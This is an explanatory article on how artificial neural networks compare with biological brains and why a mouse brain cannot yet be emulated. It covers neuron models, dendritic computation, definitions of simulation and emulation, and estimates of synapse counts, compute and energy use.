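# AI systems and the brain: how alike they are, and why a mouse brain cannot yet be emulated

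## What does it mean to liken an AI system to a brain, or to emulate one?

Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a large set of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. The name comes from the earliest of these networks, which were attempts to describe nerve cells mathematically. Some people infer from the name that AI must work roughly as a brain does, and others that AI will stay limited until engineers copy the brain more closely.

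Brain emulation is a separate and far smaller field. Its researchers try to build working computer copies of brains from measurements of their cells and connections. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this. So far, researchers have built rough models of worms, young fish and flies, but no working copy of a mouse brain.

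### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through its branches and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes are much alike, so it conveys information largely through how often and when it spikes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some sensory neurons in the fruit fly spike only once or twice a second when nothing stimulates them, while others spike more than 200 times a second in response to a stimulus. But most neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* probably do not spike, and signal instead with voltages that rise and fall smoothly.

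A synapse is a contact through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, a spike triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more likely to spike (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). When a fly tastes sugar, for example, its taste neurons spike and excite other neurons through their synapses. Those neurons excite others, and so on until a motor neuron extends the fly's feeding tube. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, act more broadly. Dopamine, for example, changes the way many neurons or synapses respond.

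Synapses also change with activity and experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. The best-known description of plasticity is Hebb's rule, which Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives in its popular form: "Cells that fire together, wire together." If one neuron repeatedly helps make another spike, the synapse between them tends to strengthen. Even *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, learns from experience. After it meets an odour together with food, it moves towards that odour more readily.

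### Units, weights and layers

The element of an artificial network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and y the output. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and no constant. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the output is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the sum and the output are both 1. The negative weight has an effect similar to that of an inhibitory synapse, but the output is only a number, without spikes or timing.

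Engineers arrange units in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A small network for reading handwritten digits might feed the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image to a layer of 100 units, whose outputs go to a last layer of ten units, one for each digit. This network has 78,400 weights in the first layer, 1,000 in the second and 110 constants, for a total of 79,510 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

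Nobody sets these parameters by hand. Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a language model's weights start out random. The model predicts the next word in a text, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the predictions become good. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model.

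### How the likeness arose

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the first such unit in 1943, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Their unit was either on or off, in imitation of a spike, and switched on when the number of its inputs that were on reached a threshold. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units could work out any statement of elementary logic. The networks did not learn, so whoever designed them had to choose every connection.

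The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in the late 1950s with the perceptron, a network whose weights changed after each mistake. The procedure raised the weights of the active inputs if the output was off when it should have been on, and lowered them if it was on when it should have been off. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can only separate cases that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can divide. It therefore cannot learn even a rule as simple as "one or the other, but not both".

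AI researchers later borrowed from the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer sheet that handles sight. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons there in cats. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, responded to an edge or bar at a certain angle in a certain place. Others, named complex cells, responded to the same angle over a range of places. They proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers of simple and complex cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

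Designs of this sort are called convolutional networks. They apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere in the image. The cortex has no known way of copying synapse strengths from place to place, so even the most brain-inspired of the successful designs differed from the brain early on. Today's language models are based even less on the brain. Attention, the component that distinguishes them, came out of work on machine translation.

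### Alike in parts, in learning or in activity

Someone who says that AI is like a brain may be making any of three claims. The first is that units correspond to neurons and weights to synapses, either in what they do or in how many there are. Researchers can test this using anatomy and cell physiology. The second is that synapses change during life in roughly the way weights change during training. Testing this requires finding out what makes a synapse stronger or weaker. The third is that activity in a trained network and in a brain represents the same picture or sentence in similar ways. Researchers test this by comparing recordings from neurons with the outputs of units.

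Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. LeCun's network had an arrangement based on the visual cortex, but it learned by backpropagation, a procedure that comes from calculus. Convolutional networks trained this way tend to develop edge detectors in their early layers, much like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. This similarity does not show that a cat's brain uses anything like backpropagation.

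An AI system can also resemble a brain in its outward behaviour, which is the likeness most users encounter. A language model, for example, can finish a sentence as a person would. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares this to the way aeroplanes fly with jet engines and a metal frame, without feathers or muscles. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, less flatteringly compares AI to glass cut to sparkle like a diamond, and says only a brain emulation would be a lab-grown diamond. The two comparisons conflict, because an aeroplane really does fly but cut glass only looks like diamond. Neither settles what, if anything, AI lacks by being built differently.

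### Simulation and emulation

Researchers who want to copy a brain need more precise terms than "alike", and they mostly take them from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap of the technologies needed for such a copy, with estimates of when computers would be powerful enough. There, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

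Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference in symbols. Let a system have an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that depends on the inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when both systems receive the same inputs and start in matching states. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when each state of one system is paired with exactly one state of the other.

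Two programs can imitate a lamp with a single button. The first stores whether the lamp is on and flips that value at each press. The second counts the presses and turns the light on when the count is odd. Both always match the lamp's behavior, so watching the light can't distinguish them. But the lamp has two states and the counter has infinitely many, so their states can't be paired one to one, and only the first program is an emulation.

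The strict definition is too demanding for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. They therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated mouse would have to behave as the original might have, but would not have to turn left exactly when the original would have.

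The hardest question is which level of detail to choose. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but not the currents in its chips. This works because engineers designed the machine and know which level matters. Nobody designed the brain, so we don't know which level matters there. Reproducing neurons and synapses may be enough, or it may be necessary to go down to individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can decide.

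Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a sufficiently complete database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. In practice, Schons describes each digital neuron as a formula with parameters, such as how fast the cell recovers after a spike and how strong each synapse is. A wiring map supplies the connections, and recordings of living neurons help to set the remaining parameters. If the hypothesis is right, emulating a brain is still a very large problem, but it becomes one of collecting data.

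In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. They expect such a model to reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, however, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. This is a thought experiment, not a test result, and it depends on the data at least as much as on the type of machine, since no program could recover from the diary a memory that left no trace there.

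An ordinary language model is a brain simulation only in a loose sense, and it is not an emulation. Schons's guide calls these models widely successful brain simulations, but his *Building Brains on a Computer* says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs. A remark quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls them simulators "in a sense", since they replicate some human behaviour, but with a different architecture. Under the 2008 definition, a simulation need only match the original's outputs, so a different architecture does not rule it out. But a language model has no single original to match, because it imitates the writing of a great many people, and nobody has compared it with one brain from a known starting state.

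Other writers make different distinctions. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat emulation as a mechanistic kind of simulation. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating it. This distinction has become more important with neuromorphic computers, whose hardware itself works in ways inspired by the brain.

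### What a brain emulation must contain

Definitions of this kind do not tell a researcher whether a given model qualifies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the final version of the survey, therefore set out what they call a minimal brain emulation. Such a model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its connections from an accurate connectome, meaning a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them;
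- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single spot with one voltage;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The usual point-neuron model is leaky integrate-and-fire, in which the neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage that leaks away and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold.

This list omits plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model could satisfy it without ever learning anything. Schons sets a stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires verified wiring for all neurons, a variety of neural and non-neural cells, and the full growth and pruning of connections. Each neuron must be a multi-compartment model, which divides the cell into many pieces, each with its own voltage. The emulation must also include interacting neuromodulators with feedback, millisecond timing and a virtual body. A table in the survey's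 preprint places much the same requirements at the full-emulation end of a scale that starts at pure simulation. Some models of the whole fly brain come close to meeting the shorter list, but Schons judged in October 2025 that no brain model was yet fully accurate biologically.

A model could meet even the stricter list of criteria and still be inaccurate. The criteria determine whether it qualifies as an emulation, but testing its accuracy requires comparing its predictions with measurements from the animal. For example, a model with every synapse in the right place but the wrong strength for most of them would qualify and still predict badly. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a different approach, which grades brain models by the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind them, and by whether new measurements can update them,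 rather than by how many neurons they contain.

The phrase "whole brain" has shifted too. The preprint applied it to models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. The final version raises this to at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, and that is the threshold used from here on. (The project page for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* dates the preprint to October 2025 and the final version to January 2026.)

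### Five nervous systems

Most of the work relevant to emulation concerns five animals. The sizes below come from the final version of the survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 |
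| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The worm's figure covers its whole body, because its neurons are spread along its length, with only about half in the head. The fly's figure excludes the roughly 33,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord.

Neuron counts understate the step from fly to mouse. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain is about 10,000 times as large, so each neuron takes up roughly 20 times as much space. Branches and synapses fill much of that space. The survey gives about 50 million synapses for the fly brain, or some 360 per neuron. For the mouse, it gives about 500 million per cubic millimetre, or a little over 3,000 per neuron if the density is the same throughout the brain.

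## How much simpler is an artificial network than a brain?

Many units in Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, take 16,384 inputs each, more than five times the roughly 3,000 synapses of an average mouse neuron. Units are simpler than neurons in how they turn inputs into an output, not in how many inputs they have.

### From a weighted sum to a branching cell

A unit in an artificial network computes y = f(Σwᵢxᵢ + b). With three inputs of 1, a weight of 5 on each and a constant of −12, the sum is 15 − 12 = 3, and the output is also 3 if f leaves positive numbers unchanged. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, a similar picture of the neuron began to dominate neuroscience in the 1940s and 1950s. It treated the neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough.

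The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds time. Its voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I(t)

where V_rest is the resting voltage, I(t) the input, and τ a time constant that determines how fast the voltage leaks away. V resets once it reaches the threshold for a spike. Without input, the distance from rest shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δt/τ) over an interval Δt.

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) used a version of the model with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, in which each excitatory input spike raises the voltage by 5 millivolts. Suppose the threshold is 12 millivolts above rest. Three input spikes that arrive together add 15 millivolts, and the model spikes. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the first 5 millivolts have shrunk to 3.0 when the second spike arrives and raises the total to 8.0. That total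 has shrunk to 4.9 when the third arrives and raises it to 9.9, so the model does not spike. If the inputs continued at this pace, the sixth would set off a spike. The unit in the first example outputs 3 whatever the timing, unless a programmer feeds it successive moments as separate inputs.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model still treats the cell as a point. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 does too, although it tracks the flow of ions through the membrane. A multi-compartment model also represents the cell's shape, by dividing the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive most of the synapses, into pieces. Each piece has its own voltage and ion channels, and current flows between neighbouring pieces. A synapse near the tip of a branch therefore affects the cell body differently from one near the cell body, and two synapses on the same branch can affect each other.

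Each step requires more computation. The usual measure is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses estimates from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Simulating one second of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP, and simulating one second of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes about a million. Multi-compartment models repeat this kind of calculation for each part of the neuron.

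### One cortical cell as a deep network

To measure how complicated a single neuron is, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks of various sizes to reproduce a neuron model's output and noted how large a network they needed.

Beniaguev and colleagues mainly studied Hay and colleagues' 2011 multi-compartment model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex. The modelled cell has 12 ion channels in each piece of dendrite. Beniaguev and colleagues placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each piece, 1,278 synapses in all, and stimulated them with random spikes at changing rates. The artificial network received the same spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the modelled cell would spike and what the voltage in its cell body would be.

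They measured the spike predictions by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Spikes are rare, so even an AUC of 0.99 allows some false alarms.

| Neuron model | Network that matched it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
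| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven hidden layers, 128 channels each | 0.991 |

A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output. A channel here is a unit that the network applies again at every moment, much as a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are necessary.

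Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, proteins found at many excitatory synapses. They pass current freely only if the chemical signal arrives when the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours have been active. Their current also lasts longer, fading in these simulations with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for AMPA receptors. Without NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough, but a single hidden unit was not, so other features of the cell contribute too.

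Beniaguev and colleagues also modelled a single nine-synapse branch of a mouse neuron. A network with four hidden units could reproduce the branch's effect on the cell body. One of the four units responded most strongly when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so even one branch can be sensitive to the order of its inputs.

It took about 600 to 900 units to match one cortical neuron, according to *In the Spotlight*, a page from Beniaguev and colleagues' own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences. (Seven layers of 128 units make 896.) Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the weights on the inputs correspond to synapses, which experience can change. The weights of the deeper layers represent the physics of the cell, which the researchers treat as fixed. A neuron is therefore less flexible than a network of that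 size.

They also called their network's size an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one, and released their data so that others could try. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a network more than a thousand times smaller. Their model keeps a small set of internal values that leak away at different rates, like the voltage in the leaky integrate-and-fire model, and a small network updates these values from the inputs. The original network needed about 10 million parameters to predict the spikes well enough. An LSTM, an older type of network with memory, needed 266,000, the new model needed 53,000, and a variant that first sums neighbouring inputs on each branch needed 8,104.

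So Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven layers partly because they chose a type of network that has no memory and must work everything out from a record of past inputs. But the cell is still more complicated than a weighted sum. The smaller model needed between 10 and 20 internal values for accurate predictions, and it did much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed its hidden layer. The variant with branches also had the advantage of information about which inputs were neighbours. Its success suggests that inputs within a branch mostly add up, and that the complicated part is how branches combine.

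### Computation in dendrites

The best-known evidence from human cells comes from *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons* (2020). Gidon and colleagues recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They found calcium spikes in the dendrites that were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold, and smaller when it was stronger. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) attributes this to ion channels that shut down when too many inputs raise the voltage at once.

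A branch with this property can compute XOR, which means "one or the other, but not both". Suppose each of two inputs has a strength of 1, and the branch responds fully at 1 and hardly at all at 2. Either input alone then produces a full response, and both together produce almost none. Gidon and colleagues showed in a computer model that human neurons could do this. Minsky and Papert proved that a one-layer perceptron cannot learn XOR, so reports of the finding often compare a single neuron to a multi-layer network. This somewhat overstates the neuron's advantage, because a single artificial unit can also compute XOR if its function f rises and then falls, though engineers rarely choose such a function.

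Simpler mechanisms also let a neuron compute things that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose a cell has four inputs, 1 and 2 on one branch and 3 and 4 on another. Each branch passes on at most 1, even when both its inputs are active, and the cell spikes if the two branches together reach 2. It will spike for inputs 1 and 3, or for 2 and 4, but not for 1 and 2 or for 3 and 4. No weighted sum with a threshold θ can do the same. Spiking in the first two cases requires w₁ + w₃ ≥ θ and w₂ + w₄ ≥ θ, so the four weights must total at least 2θ. Not spiking in the last two requires w₁ + w₂ < θ and w₃ + w₄ < θ, so the same weights must total less than 2θ. *Any neuron can perform linearly non-separable computations* extends this kind of result to compact neurons, such as granule cells, whose small dendrites do not form separate subunits.

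Human neurons may be more complicated than those of rodents. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* cites measurements of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, whose dendrites have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres per cell in humans and 5.5 in rodents. When researchers repeated Beniaguev's procedure on models of human and rat cells of this type, networks of the same size predicted the human cells' output less accurately, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*.

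Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing what a neuron can compute more directly, by teaching one a task such as reading handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success at tasks thought to need very large networks would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out something important. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher he consulted, was very sceptical that a neuron could succeed at such tasks. *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint from the research group behind the proposal, reported a version of this test on a computer. After training, a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell classified images and sounds far better than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron did. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Its performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the nonlinear effects in the dendrites or collapsed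 the branches.

The preprint greatly strengthens the case that the cell's physics allows such computations. But the researchers adjusted a model's synapses from outside, and a living neuron would have to reach similar settings through the brain's own form of learning. Recordings from living brains so far support a more modest claim, that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. Scientific American reported on a study in *Science* that provided the first direct evidence of this in animals.

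### How much of this detail matters?

A brain model might still do without most of this detail. Carlsmith collected several cases in which simple models did well. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a pyramidal cell in detail, with inputs like those in a living animal. They predicted its voltage with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) explained 94 percent of the variance in another detailed model's output with a two-layer network, in which the cell's branches form the first layer, and 82 percent with a single-layer network. These results suggest that the branches matter, but that most of the cell's behaviour can be predicted by summing its inputs.

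Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested a general reason why dendrites might add little computation. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear function takes 10, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP per step. Suppose the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the cell body adds up the branches and applies one more. The neuron then needs 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP, only 11 percent more. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more of these branches than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

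Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, was not persuaded by this argument. The argument also depends on how often a program must update a neuron's branches. Neurons spike rarely, so a program can save most of its work by computing a synapse's effect only when a spike arrives. But Carlsmith found that if the program must update the branches every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, 100 or 1,000 branches could multiply the computation by 100 or 1,000.

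Other evidence comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce much the same rhythm. A modeller who only wants to reproduce the rhythm therefore doesn't need to measure those values precisely. Eve Marder, who has long studied the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological mechanisms also help it change smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do. How much detail a model needs thus depends on how much of the circuit's behaviour it must cover.

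Experiments on dendrites in living animals suggest the opposite. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites in rats spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies, and suggested that these spikes might account for most of the energy brain tissue uses. A brain with little energy to spare would be unlikely to use it on something useless, but this does not show what the spikes do.

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a behaving animal, or stimulate them at will. Most of the tests above therefore compare a simple model with a detailed one, and the detailed one may itself be wrong. Details that hardly affect a neuron's next spike could also be necessary for learning. Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that separate compartments let synapses calculate the error signals used in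 learning.

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested whether artificial networks work better with more complicated units. They built networks from units like those in the 2023 model. For a fixed total number of parameters, a network could have many simple units or fewer complicated ones. On two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting text character by character, networks with units of intermediate complexity did best. When Spieler and colleagues quadrupled the parameters of a layer in the text task, the best design went from 512 units with 15 internal values each to 1,024 units with 25. Simple units are therefore not always the best use of parameters, at least in small networks of this type. The largest AI systems have nonetheless become very capable with enormous numbers of simple units.

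### Synapses and parameters

The size of a mouse brain, measured in synapses, is easy to estimate. At 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, the total is:

5 × 10⁸ × 440 = 2.2 × 10¹¹

or roughly 200 billion. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that density is the same everywhere. Bundles of long axons contain hardly any synapses. More than half of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are tiny granule cells with only about four excitatory inputs each. The true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

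Language models passed this number years ago. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the size of their leading models, but developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually do. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters, about five times the mouse's synapse count. Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 100 to 1,000 times the number of parameters in Kimi K2.5.

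These comparisons establish very little, because a parameter and a synapse are different things. One number can describe a synapse's average strength, but a synapse also releases its chemical unreliably, responds differently after a rapid series of spikes, and contains molecular machinery whose functions are still partly unknown. If it took ten numbers to describe each synapse, a mouse brain would need about 2 trillion numbers, more than Kimi K2.5 has parameters.

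The neurons need parameters as well. Giving each of the mouse's 70 million neurons its own copy of the 8,104-parameter model would add about 6 × 10¹¹ parameters, more than one for each synapse. Using the 10-million-parameter network of Beniaguev and colleagues instead would add 7 × 10¹⁴. Both networks predict the same cell about equally well, so a mouse brain's size in parameters can change more than a thousandfold with the choice of model. Most neurons are simpler than a layer 5 pyramidal cell, and cells of one type could share many of their parameters, which would lower both totals.

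Parameters also differ in how much they are used. In a convolutional network, a 5-by-5 grid of weights fits in 576 positions on a 28-by-28-pixel image. Reusing the same 25 weights at every position makes 14,400 connections, whereas a brain would need a separate synapse for each one. In Kimi K2.5, most parameters are idle at any moment. The model is divided into many parts called experts, and it processes each token (a word or piece of a word) with only some of them, about 32 billion parameters in all.

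Finally, a language model has as many parameters before training, when its weights are random and it produces only gibberish, as it does afterward. Likewise, the number of synapses in a brain doesn't indicate which neurons they connect or how strongly.

### How much computing does a human brain do?

Some researchers have tried to compare brains and computers by operations per second instead. The most thorough attempt is still by Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy but consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He compares this to planning a bridge by studying an existing one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it.

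Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), describes four methods.

| Method | Basis | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and learning | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹²–10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex, scaled up | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
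| Limit | The brain's power use and the physics of erasing information | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | The rate at which the brain moves information | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He relies most on the mechanistic method. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that the average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Synapses therefore receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike received, this takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron for determining when it spikes, which also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. He assumes that learning fits within the same range, and that slower signals such as neuromodulators do not add much computation even if they matter for behaviour.

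The functional method starts from a program that performs one of the brain's tasks. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ per second at ten images a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise them. Carlsmith supposes in his middle case that matching human vision would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP per second, and that the task occupies 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10¹² by these fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and small changes to them alter the answer greatly.

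The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. An ideal computer that ran on the brain's 20 watts and erased bits as ordinary computers do could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The brain may not use such operations, so this is not a strict upper limit. The communication method compares communication between neurons with communication inside computers, but Carlsmith did not check those estimates closely.

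He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in AI. That does not make an H100 equal to a brain, because a computer must also store the necessary information and move it quickly enough, and someone has to create the software.

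Carlsmith's figure also doesn't estimate the computing power needed for emulation. The estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap range from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a coarse model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at their workshop expected emulation to need a level of detail that would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. Zanichelli and colleagues add that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw speed does.

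Carlsmith's report already included the most important scientific challenge to his range. The seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for one cell, or 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ cells. He gave this result limited weight because it was new and a smaller network might exist. The 2023 model is such a network. If each of its 8,104 parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a cell needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP per second and a brain about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. This is roughly a thousandth of the earlier figure, but still above the top of his mechanistic range.

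Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a different criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He was responding to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had used Carlsmith's work to estimate when AI might reach human level. He argued that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can use 20 watts. He thought a count of the brain's operations was no better a guide, because AI and evolution use computation so differently. Carlsmith himself had said that his numbers did not imply human-level AI would come soon. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to forecasts that use Carlsmith's estimate, not to the estimate itself.

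### Power and training data

The human brain runs on 20 watts, while an H100 chip draws up to 700, or 35 times as much, but the brain may not use less energy per operation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses in the brain each second, the brain uses between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules for each spike that arrives, a range that includes the chip's figure. The brain saves energy largely by keeping most of its neurons silent at any moment, and perhaps by doing more with each signal.

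The comparison also depends on whether it includes training. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours of H100 chip time. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, around 6,000 times less. Once trained, a model can answer many people at once. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. If a person spends ten minutes writing a reply, their brain alone uses about 3.3 watt-hours. So for some tasks a trained AI system uses less energy than a person, even though creating it took far more.

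AI systems also need far more examples than people do, at least of language. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the 2025 model on which K2.5 builds, on 15.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Kimi K2 had over 100,000 times as many. In games, too, AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, played 4.9 million games against itself during training, as Carlsmith notes. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

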